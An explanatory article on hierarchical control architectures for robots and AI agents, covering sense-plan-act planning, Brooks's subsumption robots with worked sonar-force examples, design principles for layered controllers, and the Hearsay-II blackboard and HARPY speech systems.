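# Hierarchical control architectures for AI agents: perception, motivation and motor action as separate layers

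## The parts of an agent and the ways to divide its control

In robotics and artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. Robots, animals and programs that operate computers are all agents. An agent's control architecture divides the work of turning sensing into action among separate parts. A hierarchical architecture arranges those parts in layers, usually with slow, general decisions at the top and fast, specific ones at the bottom.

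Merel, Botvinick and Wayne (2019), in *Hierarchical motor control in mammals and machines*, trace the idea of layered control to the neurologist John Hughlings Jackson, who by the 1870s was describing the nervous system as a machine with three evolutionary levels. Roboticists took up layering in the 1980s and still use it. Zhou, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Control Framework, Mathematical Model, and Five-layer Closed-loop Case Study*, find no single accepted framework for robot control but see the field converging on a common basic structure.

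Suppose the owner of a home robot tells it to fetch a cup from the kitchen. The robot's battery is low, and on the way a person steps into its path. Some part of the robot has to detect the person, some part has to rank the person's safety, fetching the cup and recharging, and some part has to move the wheels.

### Basic terms

A controller is the part of an agent that maps its inputs to its actions. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains agents by trial and error, call it a policy. The controller runs in a closed loop with the body and the world, so each action changes what the agent senses next. A flat, or end-to-end, controller is trained as a whole and has no built-in divisions. A layer is a part of a controller with its own inputs, outputs and pace, placed above or below other parts.

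Perception turns raw sensor readings into something the rest of the controller can use, such as "person, one metre ahead". Motor action covers the commands to wheels, joints or muscles and the movement that follows. Motivation is the process between them that determines which goals matter now, and how much. A drive is a motivational signal that grows with a need. In the home robot, for example, the drive to recharge grows as the battery runs down. Action selection is the step that picks one action when several goals compete.

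Reward and value are easy to confuse with motivation. Reward is the number that a learning agent's training pushes it to make large over time. Zhou and colleagues give the standard definition of the total, called the return, as the expected sum of γ^t · r_t over all time steps t, where r_t is the reward at step t and γ is a discount, normally between 0 and 1, that makes later rewards count for less. Value is the return an agent can expect from a given state s. The Bellman equation defines the best achievable value in terms of itself:

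V(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ]

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. The value of a state is the immediate reward for the best action plus the discounted expected value of the next state. Being at the charger may have a high value even if it brings the home robot no immediate reward, because a charged robot can fetch many cups.

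Motivation, unlike perception and motor action, shifts while the agent is running. Merel and colleagues point out that animals have drives to feed, fight, flee and mate, while the typical agent trained by deep reinforcement learning (reinforcement learning with large neural networks) has one fairly narrow objective.

A cognitive architecture is a fixed set of memories, modules and processing rules proposed as the structure of a whole mind. *Evolving Cognitive Architectures* (2026), for example, lists perceptual, motor, intelligent, emotional and volitional components. Gat (1998) notes in *On Three-Layer Architectures* that software researchers have no agreed definition of "architecture", and settles for a set of constraints on a program's structure. Bryson, in *Cross-Paradigm Analysis of Autonomous Agent Architecture*, prefers to treat an agent architecture as a design method, a body of knowledge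 about how to build agents.

### Sense, plan, act

Until about 1985, the dominant view in AI was that a mobile robot needed three components: a sensing system that built a model of the world, a planner that used the model and a goal to produce a plan, and an execution system that carried out the plan. Gat stresses that information flowed only one way, from sensors to model to plan to motors. Researchers put almost all their effort into planning and world modelling because executing a plan seemed like running a computer program, which is easy compared with writing one.

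The Stanford Cart shows how slow this could be. *The Stanford Cart and The CMU Rover* (Moravec, 1983) describes a camera on wheels that stopped, took nine pictures, located distinctive features in them, planned a path, rolled about a metre and stopped again. Each metre took 10 to 15 minutes of computing, split about equally between capturing the images, processing them, and updating the model and plan. A 20-metre course took about five hours. A person could cross the room between stops without appearing in any picture. Outdoors, shadows moved by up to half a metre between stops, and the program tended to track their sharp edges as if they were fixed objects.

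Gat describes two ways a plan can become outdated. The world may change while the planner is still working, or one step may turn out differently than expected, so that the robot carries out the remaining steps in the wrong situation. Roboticists called the result "running researcher syndrome", after the person chasing the robot to press its emergency stop.

The early robot Shakey, which *Shakey The Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) dates to 1966 through 1972, had a program that supervised the execution of its plans. *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) explains how it worked. For every step of a plan, the program computed the minimum set of facts that had to hold for the rest of the plan to succeed. Before each action, it searched backwards from the goal for the latest point whose facts were all true in its current model. This let it stop if the goal already held, skip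 a push if the box was already in place, and retry an action that had failed. If no point in the plan fitted, it called the planner. In the worked example, a door that the model lists as open is closed, and the robot goes round through two other doors.

*Reasoning and Planning in Dynamic Domains*, a paper on Shakey's successor Flakey, objects that Shakey effectively shut off its responses to new situations and goals while travelling between those checks, apart from low-level feedback and emergency devices such as collision detectors. It adds that planners of the time could replan but could not revise their priorities. It gives the example of a space-station robot that must put off fetching a wrench when a jet fails. Fikes's program would likewise have coped with a cup that had moved, but it had no way to conclude that the cup no longer mattered.

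Faster computers solve only part of this problem. The Cart took a quarter of an hour because of the hardware of its day, and Moravec expected the next robot to run at least ten times as fast. But *Integrating Planning and Reacting in a Heterogeneous Asynchronous Architecture* argues that better engineering cannot remove some limits: a computer can do only a finite amount of computation in a finite time, no sensor can see behind a wall, and much of the world cannot be predicted reliably.

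Bryson has a different objection, which would apply even to a fast pipeline. The pipeline assumes that perception and action can be separated from thinking, but expectation and context are known to guide what people perceive, and lesion studies suggest that many limb movements need constant sensory feedback and no cognition. Neuroscientists have the same dispute. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, a wiring map of the fly's nervous system, calls the sensing-cognition-action picture the "classical sandwich" and contrasts it with an ecological theory that omits the cognition layer.

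### Four ways to divide a controller

Sense-plan-act divides a controller by function into parts that perceive, plan and act. Belief-desire-intention designs also divide by function, but into different parts. *CEAA* (2026) describes beliefs as the agent's knowledge and perceptions, and intentions as the plans it has committed to, selected from its desires. Dividing by function allows a separate part for motivation but does not require one. Sense-plan-act has no such part, and its planner takes the goal as an input.

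A designer can also divide control by behaviour. In *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot*, Brooks (1985) objected that a robot divided by function cannot run until every piece exists, and proposed layers that each perform a whole task. The lowest layer keeps the robot from touching objects, the next makes it wander without hitting things, and the one above makes it explore by heading for distant places that look reachable.

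Dividing by timescale puts slow computations above fast ones. *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture* (Matni, Ames and Doyle, 2024) describes three such layers: decision making, which sets the objective; trajectory planning, which works out a path; and feedback control, which corrects the machine's motion many times a second to keep it on that path. The humanoid in *HODAgent* (2026) follows this pattern, using names now common in robotics. System 2 interprets the request and picks an action, such as turning through a given angle. System 1 converts the action into a short series of motion commands, and System 0 tracks those commands using measurements from the robot's joints.

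There is a mathematical reason for the split. Matni and colleagues analyse a controller that must hold a quantity at zero while disturbances of up to one unit push it off at every time step. Its commands travel through a channel that carries R bits per step. In the simplest case, where an error neither grows nor shrinks by itself, a controller that reacts T steps late has a worst-case error of

T + 1 / (2^R − 1)

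If the controller has enough advance warning to act in time, the first term disappears. Otherwise, each step of delay adds a full unit of error, while each extra bit roughly halves the remaining error. In nerves of a given size, more bits mean more delay, so no single channel can be both fast and precise. The solution is to use a fast, crude loop for surprises and a slow, precise loop for things visible in advance. The home robot needs the fast loop when a wheel slips and the slow loop when it sees someone at the far end of the hall.

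The last division is by authority, meaning which layers may overrule which. A layer's authority is separate from its speed, and the top layer in a diagram is not always in charge. Gat quotes the roboticist Hartley, who found after working with Brooks's scheme that "Sometimes the low level should override higher levels." In the design of Zhou and colleagues, a constraint layer just above the physical body chooses no goals but limits every command to one that is safe to carry out. They tested it on a very small scale, in a simulation of a single swinging arm with torque capped at 1.8 newton-metres and the joint angle at 0.9 radians.

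The four divisions give different answers about the person in the hallway.

| Division | What notices the person | What ranks person, cup and charger | What moves the wheels |
|---|---|---|---|
| By function | The perception module | The motivation module, if there is one | The motor module |
| By behaviour | The avoidance layer, with its own sensing | No single part; the rules for which layer's output prevails | Whichever layer prevails |
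| By timescale | A slow layer at long range, a fast one at close range | Usually the slowest layer | The fastest layer |
| By authority | Any part with a suitable sensor | The part with the final veto | Any part, within the limits of that veto |

A system can be layered in one of these senses and flat in another. *HODAgent*, for example, is layered by timescale, but its top layer is nearly flat by function, because the same multimodal model interprets the request, selects the action, evaluates the result and decides whether to continue, stop or replan. The System 2–1–0 division does not separate what the robot perceives from what it treats as important.

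An agent can also appear to have hierarchical control when it does not. Bryson describes a hungry dog that goes to the kitchen and rattles its bowl. An observer can break this down into goals and subgoals, such as reaching the kitchen, crossing each room and placing each foot. Bryson cites the psychologists Gardner and Heyes, who warn that such a description is not evidence of hierarchical control inside the animal. A flat network trained to fetch cups would also look as if it had a plan with steps.

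### Chains of command and two-way constraint

In a strict chain of command, orders go down and only reports come back. Matni and colleagues describe how an aircraft's guidance system passes a reference trajectory down to the flight controls, which pass the tracking error back up. This feedback alone does not make the chain of command less strict, because guidance can respond to the error however its designers choose.

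In *Scaffolding layered control architectures through constraint closure* (Wilson and Prescott, 2022), layered control does not require control to flow from the top down. Lower layers can operate when the higher ones are missing, and layers constrain one another across timescales. The paper borrows a definition of a constraint as something that affects a process on that process's timescale but does not itself change on that timescale. The home robot's battery is an example. Its charge hardly changes during a single turn of the wheels, yet it limits which trips the planner can sensibly propose, and the trips the planner chooses determine how full the battery will be that night.

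Wilson and Prescott built a small model to show that fast processes can usefully influence slow ones. A slow process fixes some of 20 switches and leaves the rest open, and a fast process then sets the open ones at random, up to 1,000 times. Only one of roughly a million combinations counts as success. In the run they report, the system first hit the target after 884 slow steps and then quickly locked more switches into place, because the time the fast process needed to find the target gave the slow one a graded signal to follow. The model is abstract and controls no body, but it shows why a designer might want the lower layer to shape the upper one as well as report to it.

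### Six design principles

Merel and colleagues, then all at DeepMind, drew six principles from older ideas, recent papers and what they call craft-level insights among people building simulated bodies. The principles are best read as working knowledge, because the team did not test them against one another.

| Principle | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information factorization | Different parts receive different information | The wheel controller gets wheel readings, and only the layer above gets the camera image |
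| Partial autonomy | A lower layer behaves sensibly without commands from above | The robot stays upright and rolls straight while the planner is busy |
| Amortized control | A fast system learns to reproduce movements that were costly to work out | After many planned grasps, a network closes the hand on a cup with no new planning |
| Modular objectives | Parts train on goals of their own | The wheel controller learns from how well it holds its course, whether or not the cup arrives |
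| Multi-joint coordination | Commands address patterns of joints together | One signal closes all the fingers |
| Temporal abstraction | A higher layer decides at a coarse timescale | "Go to the kitchen" is one decision and thousands of wheel corrections |

Reinforcement-learning researchers often build temporal abstraction from options, reusable sub-behaviours that each carry a rule for when to stop.

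Flat controllers are a serious alternative to hierarchical ones. Merel and colleagues cite work by Heess and others in which a simple network, trained end to end, moved simulated bodies over varied obstacle courses and recovered when a human disturbed them. But flat controllers have trouble when goals change or when a skill has to serve a second task. A flat controller for a humanoid also starts learning by moving each joint independently, which makes useful behaviour very hard to find. Merel and colleagues instead trained small networks to imitate recorded human movements, then merged them into one low-level controller steered by a short numerical code. A high-level controller, with vision and knowledge of the task, learns only which codes to send, and it solved problems that were very difficult for flat training.

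The principles also conflict. Hiding the camera image from the wheel controller makes the controller easier to train and reuse, but also prevents it from detecting a person before contact. It can therefore handle balance on its own, but not courtesy toward people. Similarly, a layer that decides once a minute can plan further ahead, but less precisely.

None of the six principles calls for a separate motivation layer. The closest, modular objectives, covers how parts are trained but not how a running agent chooses between a cup and a charger. Merel and colleagues address that kind of choice only when discussing animals, where they argue that a full account of hierarchical control should include the assessment of drives. *Artificial Id* (2026) proposes separating an artificial agent's drive from its general reasoning, and notes that older symbolic agent designs already did this. Its experiment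 tests only the drive, and the system combining drive and reasoning remains untested.

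## Subsumption, where every layer is a complete behaviour

The best-known controller divided by behaviour is Brooks's subsumption architecture, which has no motivation layer either. It is named for the way a higher layer takes over the work of a lower one. Brooks (1985), in *A Mobile Robot Project*, began with a home robot that a shopper could buy at Sears and that would have to run for months under an untrained owner. He wanted a controller that loses ability gradually as its parts fail. He compared ordinary robot controllers to diamonds, which a single flaw ruins, and animal brains to balls of mud, which he said evolution had enlarged lump by lump. If one lump fails, a smaller ball of mud remains.

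### Eight levels of competence

Brooks set out eight levels of competence, each an informal description of what the robot should manage in any environment it meets.

| Level | What the robot can do | State in 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Avoid contact with objects, moving or still | Running on a robot |
| 1 | Wander without hitting things | Running on a robot |
| 2 | Explore by heading for distant places that look reachable | Partly built |
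| 3 | Build a map and plan routes | Not built |
| 4 | Notice changes in the fixed surroundings | Not built |
| 5 | Reason about identifiable objects and do tasks with them | Not built |
| 6 | Make and carry out plans that change the world | Not built |
| 7 | Reason about how objects behave and adjust plans to suit | Not built |

Each level includes the ones before it. The builder starts with a complete controller for level 0, debugs it thoroughly and never alters it again. The next layer can read the first layer's internal data and replace some of it, and together the two layers achieve level 1. The robot therefore works, in a limited way, as soon as the first layer is finished.

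In September 1985 Brooks could show the system running only in simulation. The version published the following March added a physical robot, later called Allen. Level 2 was supposed to find open corridors with stereo cameras, but the vision software was not ready, so a sonar routine took its place.

### Modules and wires

A layer is a network of small modules. Each module is a finite state machine, which is always in one of a few states and moves to another when a message arrives, a timer runs out or a test on its stored data gives a certain result. No module Brooks had written needed as many as sixteen states. Modules can hold a few variables and call simple arithmetic routines, but they share no memory. They send messages along fixed wires and get no acknowledgement. Each input keeps only the latest message, so an unread message is lost when the next one arrives. This happened quite often,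 but it does little harm to a robot that keeps taking new sonar readings.

A higher layer can interfere with a lower one in two ways. Suppression replaces a module's usual input with messages from the higher layer for a set time. Inhibition discards a module's output for a set time without replacing it. Allen used both. A level 2 module inhibited wandering while the robot stood still to look for a corridor, and a level 1 module suppressed the escape commands of level 0.

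### The Avoid module, with numbers

On Allen, twelve sonar sensors feed a level 0 module that maps the obstacles around the robot. The Collide module reads the map and sends a halt signal if something is directly ahead. Another module, Feelforce, treats each sonar return as a push away from the object and adds up the pushes. If the total is large enough, the Runaway module sends a command to turn and move away.

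Level 1 adds two modules. Wander picks a new heading every ten seconds or so. Avoid treats that heading as a pull and adds it to the pushes:

F = h + Σ (k / dᵢ²) · uᵢ

Here h is the pull of the desired heading, dᵢ is the distance to the i-th sonar return, uᵢ is the direction from that object towards the robot, and k sets the strength of the push. Brooks found that a wide range of force functions worked, so the values that follow are only illustrative.

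Suppose k is 1, distances are in metres, and the heading exerts a pull of 2 straight ahead. A chair 1 metre away, 45 degrees to the left, pushes with a force of 1/1² = 1, which splits into 0.71 backwards and 0.71 to the right. A wall 2 metres to the right pushes left with a force of 1/2² = 0.25. The forces add up to 2 − 0.71 = 1.29 forwards and 0.71 − 0.25 = 0.46 to the right. The combined force is about 1.37, roughly 20 degrees to the right of the original heading.

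Avoid then checks whether the movement is worth making. On Allen, it ignored any motion that would take less than a second. If one unit of force stands for one second of motion, the threshold is 1. The sum of 1.37 exceeds it, so Avoid sends the command.

With a single wall straight ahead instead of the chair and the side wall, the push at 1.5 metres is 0.44, which leaves 1.56, and the robot advances. At 0.9 metres the push is 1.23, only 0.77 remains, and Avoid sends nothing. When a sonar error placed a goal behind a wall, Allen usually got stuck this way: it drove up to the wall and stopped where push and pull nearly cancelled. A level 2 module that monitored the robot for idleness then started a search for another corridor.

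### Taking over and letting go

Avoid's command suppresses Runaway's command at the input of the module that turns the robot. The robot still avoids obstacles, because Avoid has already taken the same pushes into account. Level 2 sends headings towards its chosen goal, and these suppress Wander's random headings. These goal headings still pass through Avoid, which may change them, so level 2 has to add up the robot's actual movements to track its progress. In a simulation with errors of up to 5 percent in every turn and forward movement, the robot followed two corridors, steered round a square obstacle, and went back to wandering after it came close enough to the second goal.

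If level 2 stops sending messages, Wander's headings get through again. If level 1 stops too, Runaway's commands get through, and the robot stands in open space until something approaches. In the 1986 version, one message could keep control of a wire for a long preset time. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) describes a better rule, in which each message keeps control for only two clock ticks. Most of Brooks's robots had a tick of 0.04 seconds, so a layer that stops sending loses control after 0.08 seconds.

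A layer that fails by sending bad commands is harder to deal with than one that goes silent, because each message renews its control over the modules below, which cannot override it. Allen would still have one safeguard, stopping for an object dead ahead, because no higher layer interferes with the halt signal from Collide. Brooks's argument for robustness covers a higher layer that cannot produce its results in time, but not one that sends bad commands.

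### Allen, Genghis and Herbert

Allen was about 43 centimetres across and 76 centimetres tall, and did most of its computing on a separate machine over a radio link. It wandered around a laboratory and a machine room for a few hours without hitting anything, though Brooks adds that the moving obstacles "have been careful to move slowly". With level 0 alone, two people could herd it through doors and between rows of disk drives. With all three levels, it went around people who walked in front of it and still reached its goal, squeezing between obstacles when necessary. The Stanford Cart, which made long stops to compute, could not do this.

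Genghis was a six-legged walking robot weighing one kilogram. Its first layers made it stand up and then walk without any sensing. Later layers used force readings to adapt to rough ground, lifted the legs over obstacles, and used infrared sensors to make the robot walk only when a person was present and follow them. In *New Approaches to Robotics*, Brooks counts 57 state machines in the finished network. None of them held a model of the whole body, or even of a whole leg, since different parts of the network controlled the motors of a single leg. Genghis walked over rough terrain, and each new ability was added without changing what already worked. Brooks calls its control system "not at all hierarchical". The layers reflect the order in which he added abilities, and no layer plans a path for lower layers to follow.

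Herbert had a much harder job. Jonathan Connell programmed it to wander through offices, find empty soda cans on people's desks and take them away. Its behaviour modules sent one another no messages. A laser-based can finder lined the robot up with a can. The arm's modules read the wheel sensors, and when the wheels stopped turning, the arm began to search. The hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers. A person could therefore hand Herbert a can, and the arm would retract with it as if Herbert had found it.

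Herbert's individual behaviours worked better than the full can retrieval. Brooks reports that when the robot was parked in front of a can, on the floor or on a table, its arm reliably found the can and picked it up despite clutter. Gat writes that there is no record of Herbert completing a full can retrieval without a fault, and that up to 1998 no other subsumption robot had matched its abilities. The two accounts are compatible, because if a task has five stages and each succeeds nine times in ten, all five succeed together only about 59 percent of the time. Herbert also had no module that represented the whole errand, so it could not detect that the errand had gone wrong halfway.

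All of these results are demonstrations. Brooks acknowledges that his side has often argued from the performance of its robots and that such performance is hard to evaluate. He also notes that researchers in robotics and AI rarely ran explicit experiments with a control. Genghis shows that a robot can walk without a central body model, but not that a robot with one would have walked worse.

### Objections from robot builders

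Hartley and Pipitone tried the architecture and published criticisms of it in 1991. Their main complaint, which Gat quotes at length, was that subsumption is not modular enough. Upper layers interfere with the internal workings of lower ones, so a designer cannot develop the layers independently, and a small change to a low-level behaviour or to the vehicle can force a redesign of the whole controller.

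If an engineer doubles k in level 0 of the worked example to keep the robot further from furniture, a wall ahead stalls the robot at about 1.4 metres instead of 1 metre. Level 2 can then no longer get the robot to some goals it reached before, even though nobody has changed level 2. Brooks's rule against altering a finished layer avoids this problem only as long as the lower layers and the body stay exactly as they were.

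Brooks had already partly addressed this problem. His newer programming language grouped state machines into behaviours and prevented one behaviour from reaching inside another. He also suggested that modules could communicate through the world, as Herbert's did. Hartley and Pipitone found this useful only in a few cases, because very similar states of the world can mean different things in different contexts. For example, stationary wheels may mean that the robot has reached a can or that it is stuck against a desk.

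They also questioned the ordering itself, because low levels sometimes need to override high ones and because ranking one behaviour above another is sometimes artificial. Subsumption has no general way for a low layer to overrule a high one. Allen's halt signal does override the layers above it, but only because no one wired a higher layer to override it. Later designers added a safety veto to let low layers overrule high ones. Gat attributes the apparent limit on what these robots could do to the lack of any mechanism for managing complexity. He and others went on to build layered robots whose upper layers advise the lower ones instead of overriding them.

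### The argument over a central model

Brooks concludes from his robots that intelligence does not need a central description of the world. "The world is its own best model", he writes, because it is always up to date and contains every detail, provided the robot senses it appropriately and often enough. He also argues that no single description could serve every purpose. A puzzle about how a monkey can reach some bananas requires a description of boxes and heights, but deciding whether the bananas are rotten requires different information. Finally, he notes that evolution took billions of years to produce animals that move and sense well, and only a short time after that to produce writing and expert knowledge, and he infers that moving and sensing are the hard part.

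Brooks's robots did use representations, though. Allen kept a map of nearby obstacles and a running estimate of its own movement. A later robot, Toto, built a map out of landmarks, in which a separate group of state machines represented each place and links connected neighbouring places. Müller (2007), in *Is there a future for AI without representation?*, concludes that Brooks's systems have as much or as little representation as traditional AI, and that their distinguishing feature is the rejection of central control. Toto fits this description well, since it had a map but no central planner that used it.

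Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, accepts that sensing can replace much reasoning. A person doing a jigsaw puzzle does not need to plan ahead, because the pieces show where they fit and one correct placement never spoils another. But this works only when the scene contains enough cues and no early move leads to a trap. Making tea for guests requires more reasoning, because some of the facts that matter are in the future or in another room. The host has to work out how many cups, biscuits and saucers to bring, and how to stack them on the tray so that they don't fall on the way to the parlour.

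Kirsh argues that an agent needs concepts for such tasks. By this he means the ability to recognise a property that several things share and to consider whether other things might have it too. A grasping routine tuned to the red streak and shiny rim of a Coke can has no evident way of picking up a coffee cup, but an agent that represents both as graspable containers can apply the same skill to each. Concepts also help when an action fails, because the right remedy may differ each time and the agent needs some idea of the cause to choose it.

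Kirsh argues from examples and did not test any robots. Herbert's record is consistent with his doubts, but unreliable sensors or slow processors could also explain it. Kirsh's case is stronger on planning than on speed. Brooks holds that most action leaves no time to consult organised memories, and Kirsh answers that people choose among dozens of words within fractions of a second when they speak.

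### Where motivation sits

Brooks's first requirement for a robot was that it handle multiple goals, whose importance changes with the situation. Once a robot inspecting a railway hears a train, getting off the track matters far more than inspecting the last ten ties. Brooks let each layer pursue its own goal at the same time and used suppression to resolve conflicts at the end. The advantage he saw was that the robot need not commit to a goal early.

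The robot's priorities at any moment depend on which layers are sending signals, which changes with the situation, and on the fixed order of priority that the designer wired in. Squirt, a robot weighing about 50 grams, shows how much behaviour these two factors can produce. Its lower layer drove it in spirals until it found a dark spot. When its microphones picked up a sharp noise followed by a few minutes of silence, the upper layer suppressed the hiding behaviour and sent it towards the source of the noise. Once that movement timed out, it looked for darkness again. Squirt has no signal for fear or curiosity that could grow, fade or be weighed against another, though an observer might call it timid but curious.

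The cup-fetching robot needs more than this. Suppose a recharging layer sits above the fetching layer and starts sending commands when the battery falls below 20 percent. If the charge drops to 19 percent when the robot is a metre from its owner, it turns round and carries the cup to the charger. If the fetching layer is on top instead, a long run of requests can drain the battery completely. A designer can wire in an exception for a pair of behaviours, but a dozen behaviours make 66 pairs. Bryson identifies this as a general difficulty for fully modular designs, because it is hard to set priorities between modules without sequential or hierarchical control. Brooks listed coordinating more than about a dozen behaviours among the unsolved problems.

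In his 1985 sketch of the home robot, Brooks ranked one need above all orders. The robot had to recharge regularly "no matter what constraints are put on it by its owner". None of the layers he describes for Allen, Genghis or Herbert deals with recharging, so he never tested that ranking on these robots.

Kirsh calls the underlying idea the refrigerator model of desire. The agent opens the door, looks at what is there, and chooses according to whichever desire has grown strongest. This works for hunger against thirst, but fails when a choice of meal also involves taste, diet, comfort and the prospect of a better lunch, because no short fixed ranking covers every combination. Kirsh concludes that an agent with many desires has to manage them by weighing advantages and disadvantages, and that it needs concepts to do so. The need for weighing is easier to accept than the need for concepts, since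 an agent might compare the strengths of its drives as plain numbers. Other researchers were already loosening the fixed order. Brooks describes a voting scheme from Hughes that lets a robot use the outputs of many behaviours at once, and a method by Pattie Maes in which activation spreads through the network and switches whole behaviours on and off.

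## Blackboard systems, where specialists share one workspace

In a blackboard system, independent programs communicate only through a shared store, the blackboard, which all of them can read and change. The modules of a subsumption robot, by contrast, share no memory. The blackboard design comes from Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding program that a team at Carnegie-Mellon University developed from 1973 to 1976 with money from the US defence research agency DARPA. Hearsay-II was a perception system with no body to move, but like every agent with limited computing power, it had to decide what to work on next.

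Speech is hard to interpret because uncertainties at one stage multiply at the next. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, 1980) gives the example of a listener who cannot distinguish "till" from "tell" or "brings" from "rings", which leaves four possible phrases. Over a whole sentence, there are far too many possibilities to check one by one.

### Knowledge sources, levels and the scheduler

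Each specialist program in Hearsay-II, called a knowledge source, has a condition that describes when it can contribute and an action that makes the contribution. For example, one knowledge source turns syllables into candidate words, and another predicts which words the grammar allows next. Erman and Lesser explain in *Hearsay-II* (1978) that no knowledge source has information about which others exist or how many there are. The team could therefore add, remove or rewrite one without changing the rest.

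Knowledge sources write hypotheses on the blackboard. A hypothesis is a guess about one stretch of the recording, such as "the word 'today' occurred here". Each hypothesis has a start time, an end time and a credibility rating from 0 to 100. The blackboard has several levels, and a hypothesis at one level combines hypotheses from the level below.

| Level | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Phrase | Runs of words that the full grammar allows |
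| Word sequence | Short runs of words that could plausibly be neighbours |
| Word | Single words from the vocabulary |
| Syllable | Broad types of syllable, usually three to eight candidates for each position |
| Segment | Short pieces of sound, each compared with 98 speech-sound labels |

These levels are regions of the store, not layers of a controller, and none controls another. Information moves between them in both directions. The system identifies possible words from sounds and uses partial phrases to predict which other words to look for in the sound.

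Every change to the blackboard can satisfy the conditions of several knowledge sources. Erman and Lesser report that more than 200 tasks were often waiting at once. A scheduler gives each waiting task a priority and runs the one with the highest priority. The priority depends on the hypotheses that triggered the task, a rough description of what the task is likely to add, and the state of the best hypotheses so far. The team called this opportunistic problem solving, because the system works wherever its evidence is best instead of following a fixed order.

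### One ambiguous phrase

Erman and colleagues trace how the system processes a 2.25-second recording of the question "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?", a request to narrow down a list of computer science papers. The difficulty occurs in the quarter of a second after "are".

The system worked up from the sound and proposed 90 words, but only four were correct. It missed "any" and "Feigenbaum". It then picked four starting points, which the team called islands. Two were correct, "are" at the beginning of the sentence, rated 97, and "and Feldman" at the end, rated 90. The other two, "eight" and "Shaw and Marvin", were wrong.

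Next the system worked downwards, from the grammar to the sound. The grammar allowed 292 words after "are", and comparing them with the sound eliminated all but 15. "Reddy", the surname of one of the system's builders, had the highest rating, 85. The correct word, "any", came second with 65. A program that had to settle each word before moving on would have chosen the wrong one.

The scheduler postponed both candidates because neither rating was high enough, and moved to the other end of the sentence. There, "Feigenbaum" fitted before "and Feldman" with a rating of 80. That is lower than the 85 for "Reddy", but the scheduler also takes length into account, and "Feigenbaum" covers three times as much of the recording. The system then tried several words before "Feigenbaum". "About" scored nearly as well as "by", but the only word the grammar allowed before "about Feigenbaum and Feldman" was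 "what", which matched the sound so badly that its rating was only 10.

The system settled the second word using evidence from the end of the sentence. The grammar allowed ten words before "by Feigenbaum and Feldman", including "any" but not "Reddy". "Any" kept its score of 65, and none of the others scored above 25. Because "are any" was already on the blackboard, the system could join the two pieces into a complete sentence rated 85. It went back to check "are Reddy", got as far as "are Reddy cited by", found no good continuation and stopped.

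### How well it worked

At the end of 1976 the team tested Hearsay-II on 23 sentences it had never processed before, with a vocabulary of 1,011 words. It got at least one word wrong in 19 percent of the sentences. It misunderstood two sentences, or 9 percent, meaning that it produced a different database query than a perfect transcript would have. This met DARPA's target of a semantic error rate below 10 percent, but the sample was so small that a third misunderstood sentence would have raised the rate to 13 percent. All the sentences came from one speaker, for whom the team had tuned the system with 20 to 30 training sentences.

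Two other experiments tested the control strategy. The first compared the opportunistic scheduler with a version that ran every triggered knowledge source in rounds, in no particular order. Judged word for word, the system got 29 percent of the test sentences wrong with the scheduler and 48 percent without it, and the scheduler cut processing time by more than half. In the second, starting from islands anywhere in the sentence gave 33 percent error, against 53 percent for working from left to right. The experiments used different versions of the system, with different vocabularies, grammars and test sentences, so error rates cannot be compared between them or with the 9 percent.

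The second result is harder to interpret than the first because the experiment changed both the search order and the number of words the search started from. The left-to-right version started from single words, whereas Hearsay-II's islands were usually several words long. Two rival projects, at the research companies BBN and SRI, had found that islands did worse than some forms of left-to-right search. Erman and colleagues think this is because those projects used single-word islands, whose ratings are unreliable. They report that single-word islands also did worse in Hearsay-II.

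In earlier versions, the scheduler chose freely among tasks at every level, including sounds and syllables. This hurt the search because ratings at the low levels were too inaccurate to guide it. Even at the word level, the first pass found only about 75 percent of the words spoken, and correct words ranked, on average, between fourth and fifth among their competitors. The team therefore ran the lower levels in a fixed order and kept free scheduling for word sequences and phrases.

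### HARPY, which compiled its knowledge in advance

The same university built a competitor, HARPY, from much of the same knowledge. Its designers also wrote a grammar, a pronunciation dictionary and rules for how words run together. A compiler merged these into one network before the system processed any speech. For the 1,011-word task, the network had 15,000 nodes and took 13 hours to compile. Each path through the network represented the sounds of one permitted sentence.

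To recognise a sentence, HARPY goes through the recording one segment at a time and looks for the best-matching path. The score of a path that reaches node n at segment i is

S(n, i) = m(n, i) + best S(p, i − 1) over all nodes p that lead to n

where m(n, i) measures how well the node matches the segment. After each segment HARPY drops every path whose score falls more than a set distance behind the leader. When one path is clearly ahead, few others survive and the search is fast. When many are close, it keeps them all and slows down. HARPY thus adjusts its caution to the evidence, as Hearsay-II does, but without a scheduler or separate specialists.

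HARPY outperformed Hearsay-II in the official results of September 1976. It misunderstood 5 percent of sentences, compared with 9 percent for Hearsay-II, and needed 28 million computer instructions per second of speech, compared with 85 million. The Hearsay-II team cut its figure to 60 million over the next three months. HARPY was the only system in the programme that clearly met DARPA's targets. Erman and colleagues write that the two systems ran on the same test data, but the comparison they reprint lists 22 sentences from one man for Hearsay-II and a larger set from several men and women for HARPY. If that list is right, HARPY did better even though its test was harder.

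They offer three explanations. HARPY's efficiency let it keep weak-looking paths for longer, so it was less likely to discard the correct one. Some of Hearsay-II's knowledge was poorer, especially its rules for the joins between words, a difference they call an accident of the two projects' histories. HARPY had also received much more debugging and tuning, partly because its test runs were faster and its structure had settled earlier. No experiment separated the three. The first is a drawback of the blackboard design, and so is part of the third, since slow test runs leave less time for tuning, but better rules for word joins could have gone into either system.

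HARPY differs from the usual flat controller because nobody trained it as a whole. Its designers wrote each kind of knowledge separately and combined them only when the system ran. This is close to the amortized control that Merel and colleagues recommend, in which a fast system takes over what a slow one has worked out. Hearsay-II did the same on a small scale by checking each candidate word with a miniature HARPY network.

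The blackboard's advantage was that developers could change the knowledge sources while keeping the same framework. In January 1976, the first complete version of Hearsay-II got more than 90 percent of sentences wrong with a vocabulary of 250 words. Eight months later, the same framework was running a substantially different set of knowledge sources with four times the vocabulary. Erman and colleagues conclude that a blackboard suits problems that don't yet have a good algorithm, and that once there is one, a compiled version of it is usually faster. They also expected HARPY's single network to have trouble with tasks that need more complicated kinds of knowledge.

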